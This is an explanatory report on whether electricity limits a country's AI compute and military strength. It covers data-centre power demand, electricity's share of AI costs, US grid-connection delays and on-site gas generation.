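# Does electricity supply limit a country's AI and its military drone swarms?

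## What does it mean to say that energy limits a country's AI?

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips, which need electricity. Many officials, technology companies and defence writers now conclude that the country with the most electricity will build the strongest AI and therefore have stronger armed forces. They are usually comparing the United States, which leads the world in AI, with China, which adds far more generating capacity each year. A common example of the military power at stake is drone swarms, which are groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another.

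### Data centres, power and energy

A data centre is a building that houses servers, the computers that store and process data, along with the equipment that connects, powers and cools them. Servers take about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Storage and networking take around 5% each. Cooling's share varies most, from about 7% at the efficient sites of the largest cloud companies to over 30% at less efficient corporate ones. A traditional data centre draws between 10 and 25 megawatts, the IEA reports, and a large AI centre can draw more than 100.

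AI servers carry specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), ranks these chips as the most important physical input to AI, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. The chips are used for training and inference. Training makes a model from data, and for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) it can keep thousands of chips working in step for weeks. Inference is running the finished model, each time a person or program uses it. Inference uses more energy than training because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every day, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

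Power is the rate at which energy is delivered. One gigawatt (GW) of power running for all 8,760 hours of a year delivers 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. The IEA estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, which is equivalent to 55 GW running continuously.

A country can generate plenty of energy over a year and still lack power at a particular hour or in a particular place. Figures for generating capacity need the same care, since a gigawatt of solar panels yields a gigawatt only in strong sun. PJM, the largest American grid operator, discounts each kind of plant by how likely it is to be available when demand peaks. It counts nuclear plants at 95% of their rated capacity, gas at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%, as CSIS, in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, reports. (CSIS is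 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

The US Government Accountability Office's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) defines a swarm as three to thousands of drones that coordinate with one another, often without direct human control. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, instead defines it as the software, firmware and hardware that let one operator control many platforms on land, at sea or in the air. A swarm's AI can run on a processor inside each vehicle (onboard computing), powered by the vehicle's own battery or engine. It can also run in a distant data centre or command post that the vehicle reaches over a communications link (remote computing), which usually depends on a grid.

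### From electricity to military strength

The argument is that electricity runs chips, running chips provide compute (the calculating capacity available for AI), compute produces capable models, and capable models produce military strength.

Analysts linked compute to AI leadership and war before the worry about electricity arose. In May 2024, the National Defense University in Washington expected an advantage for the firms and nations best able to train models, process incoming data and deploy drone swarms, and it considered semiconductors central to that advantage (National Defense University, 2024). A year later, *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that access to compute would help decide whether the United States led the world in AI, provided current trends in AI development continued. Writers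 on energy have since added electricity as an earlier step in both arguments.

The last link draws the most doubt. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the belief that whoever reaches the most advanced AI first will gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. It argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors copy what works; the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. This is evidence against a permanent lead, but a better model could still be useful to an army in the meantime, and a temporary lead may be all that a military planner wants.

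Every link in the reasoning also has the same gap, because showing that AI needs electricity does not show that electricity limits AI. AI also needs data and skilled people, and *The Weakest Link*, from the policy group ARI, argues that an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input. A country that already has a surplus of one input gains nothing from more of it.

### A formula for usable compute

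Economists call an input a binding constraint when its shortage sets the total output, so that adding more of any other input changes nothing. For compute, the idea fits in one line:

> usable compute = the smaller of **N × s** and **P × (1 − L) × e**

The first term is the number of operations per second the installed chips can perform, which is the number of chips, N, times the speed of each, s. The second is the number of operations per second the available power can support. P is the power that reaches the site in watts, L is the share of that power used by cooling, networking and everything else that is not an AI chip, and e is performance per watt, the operations per second a chip performs for each watt it draws.

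Suppose an AI data centre has a supply of 250 megawatts. GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so 100 megawatts reach the chips. If each chip draws one kilowatt, the site can run 100,000 of them. If the owner has been able to buy only 60,000, they all run, and doubling the power supply would add no computing. If the owner has 200,000 chips, half of them sit idle. Doubling the power would then double the output, while another 100,000 chips would also sit idle.

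In the second case, another option is to install chips that do more work per watt. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system uses 0.81 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses 1.87, according to figures from the Chinese firm Weijin Research that the newsletter writer ruima gives in *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*. By these figures, Huawei's system does less than half as much work as Nvidia's on the same electricity supply.

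Both cases have occurred, within months of each other. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that his company was short of power rather than GPUs, and that chips would sit idle without a powered building to house them. By May 2026 chip manufacturing had replaced power as the tightest constraint on new compute, according to CNAS in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), which cites a similar statement by C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive. In November Liu (2026), in *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*, a survey for China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that power had replaced chips as the American bottleneck.

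These reports may conflict less than they appear to. CNAS notes that each company's binding constraint depends on what it has already contracted for. The two terms of the formula also affect each other over time. A company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, so chipmakers build fewer factories. A power shortage in one year can therefore lead to a chip shortage in a later one.

### Price, quantity and speed

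Even where power is the scarce input, "more electricity" can mean cheaper electricity, a larger total supply, or faster access to power at a given site. If price is the limit, the country with the cheapest electricity has the advantage because AI is cheaper to run there. If quantity is the limit, a country's total supply caps its AI. If speed is the limit, AI depends on how soon a given site can start to draw the power it needs, whatever the national total and almost whatever the price. A country can do well on one measure and badly on another, for example if it has a huge grid but a long queue to join it, or cheap hydroelectric power but not much of it.

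Writers often conflate the three versions. The IEA's April 2025 report on AI, as summarised in NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*, combines them in a single sentence, which calls affordable supply a crucial determinant of AI development and adds that countries able to deliver energy "at speed and scale" will benefit most.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that the limit is the quantity of electricity. It published *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) in September 2025. In October its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office to ask for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, roughly double what the United States added in 2024, to close an "electron gap" with China. OpenAI's public summary, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, includes the line "Electrons are the new oil". The letter presents cheaper energy as a side benefit,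 but many of its proposed remedies concern speed, including quicker permits, shorter queues for grid connections and faster building of transmission lines. The target is also set in gigawatts of capacity, which, as PJM's discounts show, could mean very different amounts of dependable power depending on what gets built. OpenAI is a very large buyer of electricity and would gain from an abundant supply.

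The CSIS paper on the electricity bottleneck, published in early 2025 and funded by OpenAI, states the speed version most clearly. It calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American compute and measures that constraint by "speed-to-power", the time a site must wait before it can draw electricity. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait had reached as much as seven years, while the IEA estimates that a data centre itself can be running in two or three. The paper argues that developers care far more about this delay than about price. It cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis site at a much higher unit cost than power from a large plant.

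A 1 GW data center that opens a quarter late may lose more revenue than it would cost to build the site its own power plant. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the cost of such a plant at about $5 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the lost revenue at about $10 billion, a figure that Liu reports. Huang sells the chips, so he may overstate the loss, and the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue. But even half of Huang's figure would equal the cost of the plant.

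Advocates of speed disagree about what causes the delay. CSIS holds that the United States has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region. On that view, speed depends partly on how much electricity the country can generate. *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues instead that America has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to the data centres. If that is correct, better connection rules could meet much of the demand for which OpenAI wants new power stations.

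A second CSIS paper, Maryam Khan Cope's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, mixes all three. She proposes that AI capability scales with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which she would measure in tokens per joule. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) She lists the speed of grid connection and the reliability and price of supply among the things that matter, and she calls the law a rule of thumb, not a law of physics. Watt's Law is the second term of the formula above without the first, so it assumes that chips are never scarce. It is a fair guide for a company with idle GPUs, but not for one still waiting for chips from TSMC.

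Two other pairs of authors apply the claim to war. Bazilian and Matisek, in *The Grid is the Arsenal*, hold that the defining strategic constraint is now "electrical capacity, not technological innovation". They point to the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces used AI to process sensor data and identify targets, and to the electricity used by the data centres that trained and ran the models. They are concerned about weapons production as well as AI, because they expect data centres and weapons plants to compete for the same power. Their claim is about both quantity and speed, since they think there is too little capacity and that building more takes too many years. Their strongest evidence is that AI and weapons production depend on electricity. They name no weapons plant that has had to cut output, and no military AI system that has stopped, for lack of it.

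Krejsa and Benich (2026) make the strongest claim in *War*, an article for the defence site War on the Rocks. They expect the ability to generate, store and direct electricity to become the "master metric of national strength". Drones need batteries, motors and onboard AI, and AI tools for cyberattack find more software flaws the more electricity they consume. Much of this concerns the manufacture of batteries and motors, and a country could have a large surplus of electricity but no battery industry. On compute, they say Chinese chipmakers are betting that systems ten times less efficient can narrow the gap if they get ten times the electricity. In the formula, e falls to a tenth and P rises tenfold, so the second term is unchanged. The first term still matters, because someone has to make enough chips to use all that power.

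### What would count as evidence

Each version predicts something different, so it is possible to test them separately.

| Version | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Developers accept delay to get cheaper power; countries with low tariffs gain a rising share of the world's compute | Developers pay well above grid prices to open sooner |
| Quantity | National compute follows national supply; developers can find no power anywhere in the country | A country with a large surplus stays behind; a country with a thin margin keeps its lead |
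| Speed | Delivered chips wait for powered buildings; grid queues outlast construction | Powered buildings wait for chips; on-site generators come into service as fast as the buildings do |

xAI's generators already sit in the right-hand column of the first row. The second row has an awkward fact in it as well, which Krejsa and Benich themselves supply: American companies account for 80% of the world's compute, in spite of China's much faster growth in electricity.

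Some commonly cited evidence cannot distinguish between the versions of the claim. CNAS found that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, for an hour cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, although older chips normally get cheaper. This shows a shortage of compute, but a lack of chips or a lack of power would produce it, since either one lowers the smaller term in the formula. The prices of the separate inputs are more informative. Some kinds of memory chip rose in price by more than 600% in 2025, which points to a constraint in chipmaking. The military claim requires even stricter evidence, such as a case in which an armed force trained a weaker model, flew fewer drones or fired fewer missiles because it lacked electricity.

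## How much electricity does advanced AI use, and how much does its price matter?

AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of it in 2025, and those built mainly for AI used about 0.5%, or 155 TWh, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The shares are higher in the United States, at 5% for all data centres and probably around 2% for AI. By comparison, air conditioning uses 12% of American electricity and lighting uses 8% (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026).

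Demand also varies widely by place. Data centres use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and over a quarter of Virginia's, so they can strain a local grid even where they use a modest share of the country's electricity.

### How reliable are the totals?

These totals are estimates from models, and they vary. S&P Global estimates that all data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, while the IEA estimates 485 TWh. Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P counts. Differences in method probably explain much of the rest. S&P starts from the capacity that companies have installed and assumes how much of it they use, whereas the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly.

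The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses shipments of servers and chips to estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It forecasts 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Of the assumptions it varies one at a time, those about inference servers make the most difference. In the central forecast, these servers run at 20% of their computing maximum in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh, more than two-thirds of what American data centres used in 2024.

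The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, expects data centres to use between 9% and 17% of American electricity generation by 2030. Quartz (2026) reports that this forecast is 60% higher than EPRI's estimate from two years earlier.

Chip sales are the best starting point for estimating AI's power demand, as opposed to its energy use. Epoch AI counted the AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, added up their rated power, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover everything else at the data centers. The result was about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. In July 2026 Ostrovsky still described AI's worldwide demand as tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York's peak.

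The 155 TWh that AI data centres used in 2025 is an average of only 18 GW. This is compatible with the larger figure, which assumes that every chip is running at full power and includes chips sold late in the year that had hardly begun to use electricity. Some may not yet have been installed in a building with power.

### Power and energy for training

In 2025 xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4, which it had trained on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. The site had a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by EPRI and Epoch AI. That was about 5% of the local utility's peak load. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, needed 22 megawatts. The largest training runs have probably grown since Grok 4. At the growth rate EPRI found, a run in mid-2026 would draw over 300 megawatts.

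Epoch AI estimates, in a figure cited by Our World in Data, that training Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh of electricity. A 150-megawatt site would use that much in 86 days, but it is only 0.2% of what AI data centres used in 2025. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for an American data centre, the electricity would have cost about $26 million.

Besides final training runs, however, companies use computing power for experiments, failed attempts and models they never release. Final runs took less than a quarter of the spending on research computing at the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai). In August 2025 Epoch AI judged that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power. Our World in Data thinks inference uses most of it. On either view, one training run makes little difference to a country's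 annual consumption. Training is demanding because it needs a lot of power at once, usually at a single site.

### Why power demand rises while chips become more efficient

The power that a training run needs depends on how much computation it involves, how efficient the hardware is and how long the run lasts:

> power = computation ÷ (efficiency × duration)

According to EPRI, the computation that goes into the largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, and training runs have lengthened by 25% to 50% a year. If they lengthen by 35% a year, the power used for training should grow by 4.2 ÷ (1.40 × 1.35), or 2.2 times a year. That matches the growth EPRI found when it looked directly at the power capacity of training sites.

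The duration of training runs is the term most likely to change. Many runs already last more than 100 days, and a company that trains for much longer risks finishing with an outdated model. EPRI therefore expects duration to grow by only 10% to 20% a year, which would make the power required grow faster, at up to 2.9 times a year. On this forecast, the largest run would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies unable to train for longer may slow the growth of computation instead of building larger sites. The forecast also leaves out limits on power supply.

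Construction plans are consistent with the 2028 figure. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI (2026) tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW of computing equipment by the second quarter of that year. The 2030 figure would be harder to reach at a single site, since the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. But a company could spread a training run over several sites, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus.

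More efficient software also reduces the electricity needed for a given result. EPRI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention in early 2025 for training models with around a tenth of the computation used for similarly capable American models. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year.

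People have responded to gains in efficiency by giving AI harder work. Google estimates that the median text question to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours. A request that involves extended reasoning by an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) uses about 50 watt-hours, roughly 200 times as much, according to IEA figures in Our World in Data. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025 despite the gains in efficiency.

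Suppose a country could never devote more than 150 megawatts to a training run. If chips' energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, after five years the country could do 5.4 times as much computation with the same power. Better software would make that computation more productive, so the country's models would keep improving. But if the computation used in the largest runs elsewhere kept growing 4.2-fold a year, it would be about 1,300 times as great after the same five years. The country could still have useful AI, but it would find it very hard to stay at the frontier.

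### The RAND forecast

RAND, an American policy research institute, forecast in February 2025 that the world's AI data centres would need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. Its paper, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?*, became a reference point for worries about electricity supply. The ITU, which repeats the forecast, puts the total for 2025 at about 21 GW.

The figure for 2025 now looks too low, if anything, because Epoch AI's count of chip sales gives about 30 GW for the end of that year, though the comparison is rough. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI estimated American AI capacity at only 5 GW and assumed that this was half the world's total. A few months of growth cannot explain a rise from 10 GW to 30 GW, so most of the gap must come from differences in method. The later estimate is probably more reliable because it is based on sales of each type of chip.

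The 2027 figure also looks plausible. From 30 GW at the end of 2025, AI capacity would need to grow by about half each year to reach 68 GW at the end of 2027. It has been growing faster than that. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expected the United States to add about 20 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026. His figure covers only the computing equipment, and he would add 20% to 30% for cooling and losses.

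Forecasts of energy use are consistent with this. The research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use 258 TWh in 2027, up from 95 TWh in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. The 2027 figure equals an average of 29 GW. The capacity needed would have to be much larger, since servers rarely run at full power and also need cooling.

The 2030 figure is much less certain. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that AI could plausibly need more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. RAND's figure is more than three times 100 GW. Estimates have risen since then. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres alone could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. If the United States then had 50–70% of the world's AI capacity, the world total would be about 140–200 GW.

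The IEA's central projection is far lower, at 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2030 (an average of 53 GW), partly because the agency expects shortages of chips and electrical equipment to slow construction. RAND described what AI could need if chip production kept growing exponentially, so its forecast could be right about demand even if nobody builds that much capacity.

### What electricity costs an AI data centre

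A country gains more from cheap electricity if electricity is a large share of the cost of running AI. Epoch AI has modelled the annual cost of a typical American AI data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment. It assumed that a large cloud company owns the data centre, that the equipment is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, and that all the power comes from the grid.

The model multiplies the 1 GW by 1.14 to cover cooling and other overheads, and by 0.71 because the equipment does not run at full power all year. The price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour is the average industrial price across states in 2024, weighted by the number of data-centre projects in each state.

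> electricity used = 1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 TWh a year
>
> electricity bill = 7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year
>
> share of total cost = $0.59 billion ÷ $8.5 billion ≈ 7%

The remaining 93% goes on servers, networking, the building, maintenance, staff, land, taxes and smaller items. Servers and buildings last several years, so the model converts their purchase price into an annual cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ), where n is the asset's life in years and r is the annual return that lenders and investors require. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, so each $1 billion spent on them adds $240 million to the annual cost. For buildings, which last longer, it is 0.13.

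If nothing else changes, different electricity prices give the following totals:

| Price per kWh | Electricity bill per year | Total cost per year | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $7.9 billion | −7% |
| 4.17 cents (half) | $0.30 billion | $8.2 billion | −3.5% |
| 8.34 cents | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | none |
| 16.68 cents (double) | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | +7% |
| 25.02 cents (triple) | $1.77 billion | $9.7 billion | +14% |

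Electricity would have to cost about $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, more than 13 times the price in the model, for the electricity bill to equal all other costs combined.

The result does not depend much on the assumptions about energy use. The factor of 1.14 is an average over the year. When load is heaviest, overheads can raise the site's power to 1.4 times that of the computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of power use. A data centre that ran at full power all year with that higher overhead would pay about $1 billion for electricity, or 11% of its total cost. A site that mostly does inference may use much less electricity than assumed in the model, which would make electricity's share smaller.

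Patel reaches nearly the same answer for a single chip. He puts the cost of owning and running an H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, at $1.40 an hour over five years, and says doubling the price of power would add about ten cents, or 7%. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its server costs from SemiAnalysis. But xAI's Memphis site provides a separate check on the ten cents. It had 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each, which would cost about nine cents an hour at Epoch AI's price and rate of use.

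Even a sharp rise in electricity prices would therefore add little to a data centre's total costs. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in the American mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and that an independent market monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of the increase. If Epoch AI's data centre paid 76% more for all its electricity, its total costs would rise by about 5%. The actual rise would be smaller, because part of a customer's bill pays for delivery. Other customers may find such an increase much harder to bear.

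Electricity prices are therefore a weak limit on frontier AI. Electricity at half the American price would save an AI company about 3.5% of its costs, and better chips save far more. Patel says that every two years Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its chips while raising the price by 50% to 100%. On those figures, each new generation cuts the price of a given amount of computing power by at least a third. Computing power would therefore cost less in a country with expensive electricity and the latest chips than in one with free electricity and the previous generation of chips.

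### When price would matter more

Cheaper chips would make electricity a larger share of the total cost. If every cost in Epoch AI's model except electricity fell by half, electricity's share would rise from 7% to 13%, and doubling its price would then add 13% to the total. Costs may already be falling. The model's total is now $8.5 million a year per megawatt of equipment, down from $10.8 million in an earlier version for a smaller site with H100 servers, although some of the difference comes from newer data. Less efficient chips would also raise electricity's share.

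Longer chip lives also raise electricity's share of the total, since the owner can spread the purchase price over more years while the annual electricity bill stays the same. If the computing equipment lasts three years, Epoch AI's total is about $13 billion a year, of which electricity is less than 5%. If it lasts seven, the total is about $7 billion a year and electricity is more than 8%. Patel thinks that a shortage of chips is already extending the useful life of old ones, and that an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago because it can run much better models. But even if chips lasted seven years and all the other costs then halved, electricity would make up only about 16% of the total.

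The price of electricity matters most to a company with a thin profit margin. Patel has seen AI companies agree to rent H100s for as much as $2.40 an hour, which leaves the owner a profit of $1.00 on costs of $1.40. Doubling the price of power would reduce that profit by a tenth. At a rent of $1.50, the same increase would eliminate the profit. The IEA describes energy-intensive manufacturing as a business in which energy is a critical input and margins tend to be low.

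The price of electricity could matter more to AI if chips were plentiful. Patel describes a case in which newer chips push the rent of an H100 down to $1.00 an hour and then to $0.70. An owner who had paid full price for the chip would lose money, but would still do better to keep it running, because the electricity costs only about ten cents an hour. Rents would have to fall much further before the price of electricity decided whether an H100 was worth running.

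## Is power the main thing slowing AI construction in the United States?

AI companies can easily afford electricity, but they may wait years to get it. The grid infrastructure that supplies an American data centre takes three to seven years to build, according to the Dutch bank Rabobank, far longer than the data centre itself. That is why many people in the industry call power the bottleneck. However, some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power, and a site with power still needs chips, workers, permits and money.

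### How a data centre gets power

A developer first applies to the local utility, stating how much power the site will need and when. According to Goldman Sachs, developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site. The queues therefore contain many projects that nobody will build. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new demand, nearly five times the state's record peak. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) dismisses 311 GW of data-centre demand in Texas as "phantom".

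The utility then studies whether its lines, substations and power supply could serve the site in the busiest hours of the year. If not, it must strengthen the network, sometimes far from the site, before connecting the customer. Published waiting times usually cover both the study and this work. Knuhtsen and colleagues put them at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. The waits are long partly because American electricity demand barely grew for about 25 years, so utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", according to the grid consultant Rob Gramlich, quoted in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026).

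The site also needs a substation, where transformers lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the data centre can use, and switchgear, which controls the current and cuts it off after a fault. Most critical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. One transformer part, the tap-changer bushing, takes three to five years, and manufacturers cannot deliver a large transformer without it. Several big suppliers, including GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, are booked three to four years ahead for their main products. New factories will help only slowly. Hitachi announced one in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

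If the region has too little generation, someone has to build more, and new power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid. Mills (2026) writes in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that about 2,600 GW of proposed generation and storage is waiting to join the American grid, more than twice the capacity already on it. The median wait from application to operation is about five years, though that figure appears to describe power plants, not data centres. Many of the proposed plants may never be built.

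The last step is to energise the site, which means switching on the supply in stages and testing the electrical and cooling equipment before the chips can run. This can take longer than putting up the building, as it did at a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius. The developer promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 and put up the building's shell very fast, but some suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took months to install. In mid-December, about 25 megawatts were running.

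These waits overlap, because a developer can order transformers while the utility is still doing its study. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts the whole process at 5.3 years for the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon), and 8.4 years for everyone else. Almost all of the difference comes before construction, in a phase that takes hyperscalers 3 years and others 5.7. Hyperscalers hold land in many places, know the local officials and can pay suppliers early to reserve equipment. These advantages would matter less if every developer simply had to wait its turn for the grid.

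### Signs that power is short

The best-known evidence is Satya Nadella's remark about Microsoft's idle chips. He said he lacked "warm shells", an industry term for finished buildings with power and cooling. A slow grid connection can cause a shortage of warm shells, but so can late transformers or too few electricians. His remark shows that chips were not Microsoft's tightest limit at the time, but not that the United States was generating too little electricity.

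The capacity auctions run by PJM, whose grid covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, are better evidence of a shortage of generation. In these auctions PJM pays power plant owners to have their plants available in a future year, aiming for enough capacity to meet the forecast peak plus a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. In July PJM (2026) announced that it had secured 138,318 megawatts for the year beginning in mid-2028, after its usual discounts for each kind of plant. This was about 6,800 megawatts short of its target, a gap equal to about 5% of what it had bought. It was the second auction in a row to fall short, and PJM blames both shortfalls on the rapid growth of large users, chiefly data centres.

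Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, reports that prices in the auction reached the maximum allowed and still did not attract enough supply. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy concludes that the system neither brings in new plants nor persuades customers to use less electricity at peak times. But the shortfall is a thin safety margin in 2028, based on a forecast of demand, and not a current lack of electricity. Ostrovsky notes that some observers blame the region's recent price rises more on flawed forecasts by the grid operator than on actual growth in demand.

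Another common statistic is the insurance broker Howden's calculation, reported by Arshad, that power to American data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and grid capacity by only 2%. This is weaker evidence of a power shortage than it seems, because data centres took only about 5% of that capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% on that share adds about 1% of the grid's capacity in a year, less than the 2% by which the grid grew. The grid is strained because other customers also need new capacity, data centres cluster in a few regions, and their growth is accelerating.

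Reliance on imported equipment is another weakness. In April 2026 a Bloomberg article argued that the American build-out depended on Chinese electrical parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues agree that American companies use these parts, but argue that Chinese manufacturers are relieving the shortage. They believe that xAI uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan, and they report that several American firms now act as brokers for such parts. Chinese parts therefore speed up American construction for now, but a ban or trade dispute could lengthen the waits again.

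### Did half of the projects for 2026 slip?

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) forecast that 30% to 50% of the large data-centre capacity due worldwide that year would not open by year-end. At least 16 GW was due, across about 140 projects. According to Latitude Media (2026), only 5 GW was under construction, mostly in the United States, and a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the other 11 GW showed no signs of construction, although a large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition for the delays.

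Some data centre delays are normal. Goldman Sachs finds that only about 72% of the data centres due within a year have historically opened on time, and Sightline counts 26% of the projects due in 2025 as late. The low end of Sightline's forecast for 2026 is therefore barely worse than an ordinary year, but the high end would be much worse.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject at least the headline version of the forecast, that half of American capacity for 2026 would be late or cancelled. Sightline counted about 12 GW due in the United States, with 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis finds from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. On this view, much of what Sightline counted as late was never going to open in 2026. For example, one developer announced a 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW would start that year, but satellite images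 show no work on the site.

SemiAnalysis also revised its own forecasts very little. In the six months to June 2026, its estimate of North American capacity at the end of the year moved by about 1% for buildings that hyperscalers construct for themselves and by less than 5% for those that other companies build and lease out. These estimates are forecasts rather than counts of what opened, and SemiAnalysis, which sells them to investors and equipment makers, has an obvious interest in disparaging a rival's numbers.

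The full result for 2026 will not be known until after the year ends. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) covered an outlook from a firm called Currence that seemed to confirm Sightline's forecast. But the outlook gave the same figures for projects, capacity and construction, so it adds no new evidence. Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of the capacity due within a year to open on time, which means about 40% would be late, within Sightline's range. BloombergNEF, however, raised its forecast of American capacity in 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW. Both sides may be largely right, since developers miss many of the dates they announce, but analysts who never believed those dates have had little reason to change their totals.

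Power is only one cause of the delays. Goldman Sachs finds that shortages of parts and labour are the most common causes. At the Abilene site in Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI, about 5,000 people were working on 1.2 GW of capacity. At that ratio, 20 GW would need more than 80,000 workers. Patel, who is generally optimistic about construction, calls labour a huge constraint and expects companies to respond by assembling more of each data centre in Asian factories.

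### Making power on site

xAI used gas generators to bring a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis into service in 122 days. The most efficient gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which use the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine. Only three companies make the large turbines for these plants, and Musk has said the wait for the turbine blades he wanted runs past 2030.

Patel replies that a data centre does not need an efficient plant. It can use turbines adapted from aircraft engines, piston engines, cargo ship engines, or fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction. He tracks 16 manufacturers of these. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity and the alternatives can cost $3,500, but even the higher price adds only a few cents to the hourly cost of a chip. The asset manager Brookfield has backed one of these alternatives,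 announcing plans in October 2025 to spend $5 billion on Bloom Energy fuel cells for AI data centres, according to S&P Global (2025).

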